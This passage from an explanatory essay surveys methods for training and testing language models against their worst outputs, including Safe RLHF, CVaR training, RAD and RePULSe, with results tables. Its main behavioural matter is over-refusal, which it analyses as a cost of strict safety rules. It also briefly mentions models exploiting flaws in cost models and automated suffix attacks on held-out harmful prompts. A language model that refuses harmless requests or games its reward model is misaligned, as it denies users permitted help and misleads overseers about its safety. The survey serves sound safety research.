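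Another remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each checkpoint. Snell and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. With 20 checkpoints and a total of 5 percent, each gets 0.25 percent. The number of prompts needed for the 99th percentile rises from 299 to 597, and the rule of three becomes a rule of six. Developers can then choose freely among the 20 checkpoints with a test only about twice as large. If they don't know how many checkpoints there will be, they can give the *j*th one a chance of error of 5 percent divided by *j*(*j* + 1). These shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however long the run lasts.

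The division protects developers only if the test does not influence training. If they add failing test prompts to the training data, later checkpoints will do well on the test for reasons that don't apply to other prompts.

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) used these methods to choose among 20 system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's message, for Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. They required 95 percent confidence that at least 92.5 percent of replies would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. They used 3,500 user requests to find which system prompts met this limit, and from those chose the one with the most helpful replies on average.

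The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness overall exceeded the toxicity limit on held-out requests, while the one chosen under the limit met it. The two prompts were very similar. The first told the chatbot to give accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the second told it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. With the first prompt, the reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested a way to sabotage a roller coaster, a request the chatbot refused when given the second prompt.

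This rule applies to single replies, so it limits the share of toxic replies but doesn't show whether those replies come from a few requests that fail often. A limit at the 92.5th percentile allows up to 7.5 percent of replies to be toxic to any degree. The experiment shows how to enforce a quantile rule, but a developer concerned about dangerous instructions would need a much higher percentile and far more requests.

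All these guarantees assume that the test prompts come from the same source as deployment prompts. Zollo and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. A bound based on ordinary requests put the median toxicity score at no more than 0.00078, but on prompts written by people trying to cause harm, the median was 0.00083, slightly above the bound. They then estimated how much more common each kind of request was among the harmful prompts and resampled the ordinary requests to match. The new bound, 0.0154, held but was about 19 times the actual value. This correction needs examples of the new prompts, though not scores for the replies, so it can't cover attacks that nobody has anticipated.

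### Matching the rule to the harm

The case for averages is strongest when failures are frequent and each does limited harm. If every failure does about the same damage and real requests resemble the test, total harm is the number of requests times the average failure rate times the harm per failure, however the failures are spread. If the failures are rude replies, checkpoint A is better than B because it produces half as many. Averages are also easier to measure and less sensitive to a few bad labels.

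A defender of averages can extend this argument to severe harms by weighting each failure by the damage it does, so that one as damaging as 10,000 others counts 10,000 times. This gives the right answer for anyone who wants to minimise expected harm, if the weights and frequencies are accurate. But nobody knows the weights for catastrophic failures precisely, and the frequencies change when people discover which prompts cause failures.

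*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when scores are graded, very safe replies can also offset harmful ones in the average. If a dangerous reply loses 10 points, raising the scores of 1,000 good replies by 0.01 each leaves the average unchanged. A tail average prevents most of this offsetting, because improvements to good replies lie outside the tail.

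The stricter rules suit different concerns. The any-of-*k* rate fits cases where a persistent user needs only one success to cause harm, such as getting instructions for a weapon. The worst category fits cases where a known group of people could bear most of the failures. A quantile is useful when developers expect a few prompts to be mislabelled or impossible, because it lets them set aside a fixed share of prompts. A tail average is better when the severity of the cases in that share matters. The maximum suits a short list of prompts on which any failure is unacceptable, provided people have checked every prompt.

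The size of the tail is also a choice. Liu and colleagues argue for a small share where even rare harmful outputs are unacceptable, as in medical or legal advice. They favour a larger share, which behaves more like an average, for casual conversation and creative writing, where too much caution makes replies less helpful or varied.

Developers can combine the two measures. Liang and Yu use

(1 − *λ*) × average + *λ* × tail average

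where *λ* is between 0 and 1. An equal weighting is less balanced than it sounds. At checkpoint A, with *λ* = 0.5, the result is 16.5 percent, of which the average contributes only 0.24 points. The two terms would contribute equally at a *λ* of about 1.4 percent, and that value would be different for another checkpoint. Separate limits on the average and the tail are easier to interpret, and they prevent a gain on one from excusing a loss on the other.

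Strict rules can make a model less useful. In Snell and colleagues' photograph test, choosing the model's settings by the tail average improved the guarantee on the tail by 4 percent, from 0.472 to 0.453, but worsened the guarantee on the mean by 22 percent, from 0.088 to 0.107. In safety training, strict rules often lead to over-refusal. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests and 10 million harmless ones a day, and the harmful requests resemble those in the test. Reducing the failure rate of A's five worst prompts from 60 to 1 percent would prevent about 30 failures a day. If it also made the model refuse an additional 0.1 percent of the harmless requests, the model would needlessly refuse 10,000 more requests a day, or about 340 for each failure prevented. Many developers would accept that many refusals to prevent detailed help with a poisoning, but few would accept them to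 prevent an insult.

Some thresholds cannot be met. A model cannot tell a nurse from a poisoner if both send the same words, so if training could stop only when the worst case fell below a limit, developers would have to train endlessly or have the model refuse both. A rule that every checkpoint fails also doesn't help developers choose between checkpoints, which was one reason the organisers of the NeurIPS unlearning competition rejected a worst-image score.

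Developers can avoid some of these problems by deciding before training what to do about a prompt that never passes. They could correct its label, clarify the policy, or have a separate classifier handle such requests. If they decide only after seeing the results, they may be tempted to remove whichever prompts are blocking the model's release.

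## Training directly against the worst outcomes

A stopping rule only lets developers select among the checkpoints that training produces. If training minimises an average, a stricter rule makes them wait longer or reject more checkpoints, but it doesn't change how each step updates the model. Developers can change those updates by changing the training objective.

In the toy model of slow progress, the rare cases took 100,000 steps to reach a failure probability of 0.1 percent. Multiplying the loss on those cases by 100 would cut this to 1,000 steps. In practice, developers seldom know in advance which cases to weight, and very large weights can make training unstable.

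### Safe RLHF and the average cost

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies, and the language model then trains to earn high rewards. If a single reward covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a reply can make up for being harmful by being very helpful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore uses a separate cost model for harm. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the cost model learns which of two replies is safer, and also learns to give unsafe replies positive costs and safe replies negative ones. The language model then trains to

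maximise: mean reward − *β* × distance from the original model

subject to: mean cost ≤ *τ*

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty for changing the model and *τ* is the cost limit. To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts *λ* times the cost from each reply's reward. It alternates between updating the model and updating *λ*, which rises while a moving average of the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

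Suppose the limit on mean cost is −5. Every reply from model A has a cost of −5. For model B, 95 percent of replies have a cost of −6 and the other 5 percent have a cost of +14. Both models have a mean cost of −5, so both meet the limit, although one in 20 of model B's replies is dangerous.

A stricter version would require every possible reply to have a cost below zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that this problem is hard to solve with neural networks, so many researchers limit the expected cost instead.

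The average limit still reduces harm considerably. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a widely used dataset of safety preferences, shows that costs on prompts designed to draw out harm shifted downwards after Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applied Safe RLHF to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. By the cost model's scores, the share of safe replies to BeaverTails test prompts rose from 55 to 93 percent. On HarmBench, which was not used in training, GPT-4o-mini served as an independent judge and rated the Safe RLHF model less harmful than the starting model on 68 percent of prompts and more harmful on 12 percent.

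A later method, HC-RLHF, adds a check on held-out data. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as replacing the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee. The check guards against a mean that looks low by chance, but models A and B would still have the same mean.

### Weighting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average over all examples with the average over the worst group:

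minimise: max over groups *g* of (mean loss in group *g*)

A common way to train against the worst outcomes is to give each group a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. If one group's loss stays 1 point above another's and the growth rate is 0.1, its weight relative to the other group's rises by about 11 percent per step and is more than seven times as large after 20 steps.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this method fails when used on its own with large neural networks. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. Weighting some groups more heavily then makes almost no difference, because no group has much loss left to reduce. The network can still do badly on new examples from some groups.

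Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group in held-out data once the researchers combined it with early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large network weights. Either measure keeps the network from fitting every training example. The gains were 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. Researchers using the new objective therefore still had to decide when to stop training.

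These were classification tasks with known correct answers, so the results did not depend on a judge, and over-refusal did not arise. A language model might have a similar problem if it learned to refuse every training prompt in a category without learning to recognise the category. Group DRO also requires developers to define the groups beforehand, and it still averages over the prompts in each group. In the previous section's example, checkpoint A's worst topic had 20 hard prompts and 30 easy ones, and each easy prompt would count as much as each hard one.

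### Training on the worst share of outputs

CVaR training maximises the mean reward over the lowest-reward fraction of outputs and does not require groups. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied this to language models with RA-RLHF, which ranks sampled outputs by reward and updates the model using the low-reward ones.

Training only on the worst outputs wastes most of the samples. Suppose the algorithm draws 32 outputs for a prompt. If the tail is the worst 10 percent, about three outputs fall in it. If the tail is the worst 1 percent, there is a 72 percent chance that none do (0.99³²). If rewards vary about as much within the tail as they do overall, estimating the tail's mean as precisely as the overall mean takes about 1/*s* times as many samples, where *s* is the fraction of outputs in the tail.

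Liu and colleagues use a second, small network to predict the reward *η* that separates the tail from the other outputs. A reply with reward *G* then receives the training score

*η* − (1/*s*) max(*η* − *G*, 0)

Here *G* already includes the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose *s* is 0.1 and the threshold *η* is 2. Replies with rewards of 3 and 9 both score 2, so the model gains nothing by making good replies better. A reply with a reward of −1 falls 3 points short of the threshold and scores −28. During training, each reply above the threshold raises it by one unit and each reply below lowers it by nine, so it settles where a tenth of the replies are below it.

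The tail here is the worst share *s* of outputs to each prompt, and the objective averages the results from these tails over all prompts, which is quite different from averaging over the worst prompts. If each reply were either safe or a failure, a prompt with failure probability *p* would have a tail failure rate of *p*/*s*, capped at 100 percent. With *s* at 10 percent, the average over prompts would be 2.2 percent for checkpoint A and 10 percent for checkpoint B. A would therefore score better, even though it has five prompts that fail 60 percent of the time. Cutting those prompts' failure probability from 60 to 20 percent would not improve the objective, because their worst tenth of replies would still all be failures. Graded rewards reduce this problem because making a bad reply less bad then improves the objective.

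#### One model for several risk levels

RA-RLHF trains a separate model for each tail share. Liu and colleagues instead train one model that takes the share as an input. A small gating network uses the share to mix five sets of extra parameters into the model's attention layers. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, this added about 1 percent more parameters and 8 percent more training time.

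They trained on tail shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent and tested on the shares in between, using held-out prompts and 64 outputs per prompt. The table gives safety scores, where higher is safer, for prompts covering 19 categories of harm. The scores come from the same cost model used in training.

| Model | Mean of worst 20% of outputs | Mean of worst 80% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia-70M | −2.83 | −2.38 |
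| RA-RLHF, trained on worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF, trained on worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 10 percent of outputs gave much better scores in the tail than training on nearly all outputs, and slightly better scores even on the broad measure. This is good evidence for tail training, as judged by the cost model. The evidence for adjustable risk is weaker, because the model trained on the worst 10 percent scored within 0.1 points of the risk-conditioned model on both measures, and scores varied by more than that between training runs.

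As an independent check, Liu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B score the safety of replies. The original model won almost no comparisons against the risk-conditioned model. The best RA-RLHF model trained at one of the five shares won 42 to 47 percent, and models trained for each tested share won 53 to 56 percent. The reported comparisons leave out the model trained on the worst 90 percent, so they don't show whether the large tail improvement in the table holds under a different judge. Because all these scores measure safety, a model could earn high ones by refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

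### Comparing whole distributions

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the new model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model. It is based on first-order stochastic dominance, which counts the new model as better if its cost is no higher than the reference's at any quantile. Neither model A nor model B is better than the other in this sense, because B has lower costs at most quantiles but A has lower costs in the worst 5 percent.

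Since many pairs of models can't be ranked this way, RAD uses a measure of improvement:

∫ *w*(*u*) max(*Q*ᵣ(*u*) − *Q*ₙ(*u*), 0) d*u* ≥ *κ*

*Q*ᵣ and *Q*ₙ are the cost quantiles of the reference and new models, *w* is a weight for each quantile, and *κ* is the required improvement. During training, the algorithm pools the costs of sampled outputs across prompts and matches the two models' costs in order of size. It smooths this matching so that training can use gradient methods.

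The measure is weaker than true dominance because quantiles that get worse count as zero instead of subtracting from the total. Suppose every reply from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model's cost is −12 on 90 percent of replies and +30 on the rest. With equal weights, the improvement is 10.8, which passes the researchers' requirement of 10 even though the worst tenth has become much worse. The mean cost is −7.8, so this model would fail the matching Safe RLHF limit of −10. Any model that met that limit would also pass RAD with equal weights, so equal-weighted RAD is the looser constraint. Chittepu and colleagues reply that, in practice, the amount by which quantiles get worse usually approaches zero as training converges.

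Weights that emphasise the tail make the method more useful. If all the weight is on the worst tenth, the model in the example shows no improvement and fails. The power weighting, *w*(*u*) = 3*u*², and the exponential weighting are smoother. They avoid a sharp cut-off, and each puts about 27 percent of the weight on the worst tenth. Both give weighted averages of quantiles, which Snell and colleagues bound when testing a finished model.

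The table compares five versions of RAD with Safe RLHF. The second column uses held-out BeaverTails prompts and the training cost model. The last three columns use HarmBench prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | Safe replies | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
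| RAD, worst tenth | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

Focusing on the worst tenth cut the share of unsafe replies from 7 to 3 percent by the cost model's scores. It also gave up about 9 percent of Safe RLHF's reduction in average cost, a tradeoff that a tail objective is meant to make. But on HarmBench, scored by the independent judge, its lead of 3.7 points was smaller than the variation across three training runs. The power weighting had the clearest advantage there, with a lead of nearly 10 points and little variation. Two other weightings, not in the table, had no clear advantage on HarmBench.

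The version focused on the worst tenth scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, as measured by the reward model, while the power and exponential versions scored about the same as Safe RLHF. On this evidence, a weighting that rises gradually towards the tail is better than a sharp cut-off. However, the helpfulness scores come from replies to BeaverTails prompts and don't measure how often the models refuse ordinary harmless requests.

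### Searching for bad outputs during training

All the methods above learn from outputs that the model happens to produce, so they run short of failures as the model improves. RePULSe, the method that Zhao and colleagues tried on DistilGPT2, trains a second model to supply them. The second model aims to produce replies in proportion to

*P*(*x*) *e*^(−*βr*(*x*))

where *P*(*x*) is the main model's probability of writing reply *x*, *r*(*x*) is its reward, and *β* now controls how strongly the search favours low rewards. With *β* = 1, a reply that scores 5 points lower than another becomes 148 times as prominent relative to its ordinary probability. Including *P*(*x*) keeps the search focused on bad replies that the main model might actually write. Each training step works as follows:

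1. The second model writes several replies to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. Each reply gets a weight equal to the target above divided by the second model's probability of writing it. The algorithm scales the weights for each prompt to add up to 1.
3. The second model trains to match the target more closely, using a loss that encourages it to cover many kinds of bad reply.
4. The main model writes its own replies and learns from their rewards in the usual way. The same update also lowers the probability of the second model's replies, in proportion to their weights.

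Zhao and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad replies in step 4. If three replies have rewards of −8, −7 and −6, the last is above the group's average, so the algorithm makes it more likely. As a result, the main model quickly learned to write replies that were bad but not the worst. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by lowering the probability of all the bad replies. RULE, the unlearning method, also trains against sampled failures, but it samples them from the model being trained.

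The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with replies of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with replies of up to 100. Both models trained on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. Zhao and colleagues counted a reply as bad if its reward fell below a strict threshold, and tested on held-out prompts from the same sources. They gave every method the same total number of samples. Because RePULSe's second model also needs samples, its main model got half as many updates as it did under the other methods.

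Even so, on both models, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return (reward minus the penalty for departing from the original model) and the rate of bad replies. For SmolLM, the advantage appeared at the lowest rates of bad replies. The results were similar when the researchers measured average return over the worst 0.01 percent of SmolLM's replies and the worst 0.3 percent of Llama's. These fractions are far smaller than the 10 percent in Liu and colleagues' training, though SmolLM's worst 0.01 percent is only five replies per training run.

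RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. The researchers used an automated method to find a suffix for each of ten held-out harmful prompts, then sampled 1,000 replies. An attack succeeded if any reply fell below the threshold. Attacks succeeded less often with RePULSe than with the other methods, but with only ten prompts, each one changes a training run's success rate by 10 percentage points.

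The same reward model was used to guide the training and identify the bad replies, so none of these results was independently evaluated. Average return stayed competitive. In sample replies, the trained models still explained how to unblock a drain and why drinking water is healthy, but a few examples can't establish how often the models refuse harmless requests.

The advantage also depended on how long training ran. With a weaker penalty for changing the model, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell far behind methods that made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect it to outperform them eventually in that setting too. They also warn that a well-trained starting model, the kind frontier developers have, may produce too few bad replies for the second model to learn from. Since the second model is trained to be harmful, a capable one could do serious damage if it leaked.

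### Errors in the cost model

Tail training depends most on the scores that are hardest to get right, because a cost model learns from people's judgements and its examples may include few severe failures. As in testing, false alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare, and training would then mostly teach the model to avoid harmless replies. Missing a real failure is worse for safety, because a dangerous reply scored as safe never enters the tail, whatever share the developers choose.

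Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their cost models are imperfect and that a language model can learn to exploit the flaws. They cite the Gemma results as evidence that the gains don't depend entirely on one cost model. They also suggest having people score a set of replies to each prompt and averaging the worst of those scores. Zhao and colleagues chose strict thresholds partly to avoid counting nonsense as harmful, and accepted that this would miss some bad replies.

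RAD's results show why a second judge matters. The version focused on the worst tenth scored clearly safer than Safe RLHF under the cost model, but about as safe when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The two tests also used different prompts, so the cost model's errors may not fully explain the difference.

### Choosing what counts as the tail

Another objection is that the method gives developers no basis for choosing between, say, the worst 10 percent and the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes to train on. Liu and colleagues reply that CVaR has this problem wherever people use it. Other fields have no generally accepted procedure for choosing the share either. They follow regulations or compare results at several shares, and energy researchers often use shares between 1 and 10 percent.

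A risk-conditioned model lets developers postpone the choice of share until after training, but someone still has to make it. A user could pick a large share to make the model less cautious, so Liu and colleagues recommend that high-stakes services restrict the setting to a tested range and log each choice. The smallest share in their experiments was 10 percent. At that share, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies makes up only one in 1,000 of the worst replies, so it would need a very low reward to influence training much.

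Chittepu and colleagues would have developers choose weights that reflect how much risk is acceptable in a particular use. Smooth weights keep the result from depending on a single cut-off, but developers still have to decide how steeply the weights rise.

### Prompts missing from the data

No weighting can help with a prompt that never appears in training, unless the model generalises from similar prompts. Zhao and colleagues reply that RePULSe works with any set of prompts and complements adversarial training. Red-teamers or an automated attacker such as GPT-Red could find prompts that cause failures, and RePULSe could then find rare bad replies to those prompts. This is sensible, but developers would still depend just as much on red-teamers or the automated attacker to find the prompts.

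Held-out prompts from the training sources are a weak test for this problem. The HarmBench comparison is a better test because its prompts came from elsewhere. In that comparison, the tail-weighted versions of RAD led Safe RLHF by at most 10 points.
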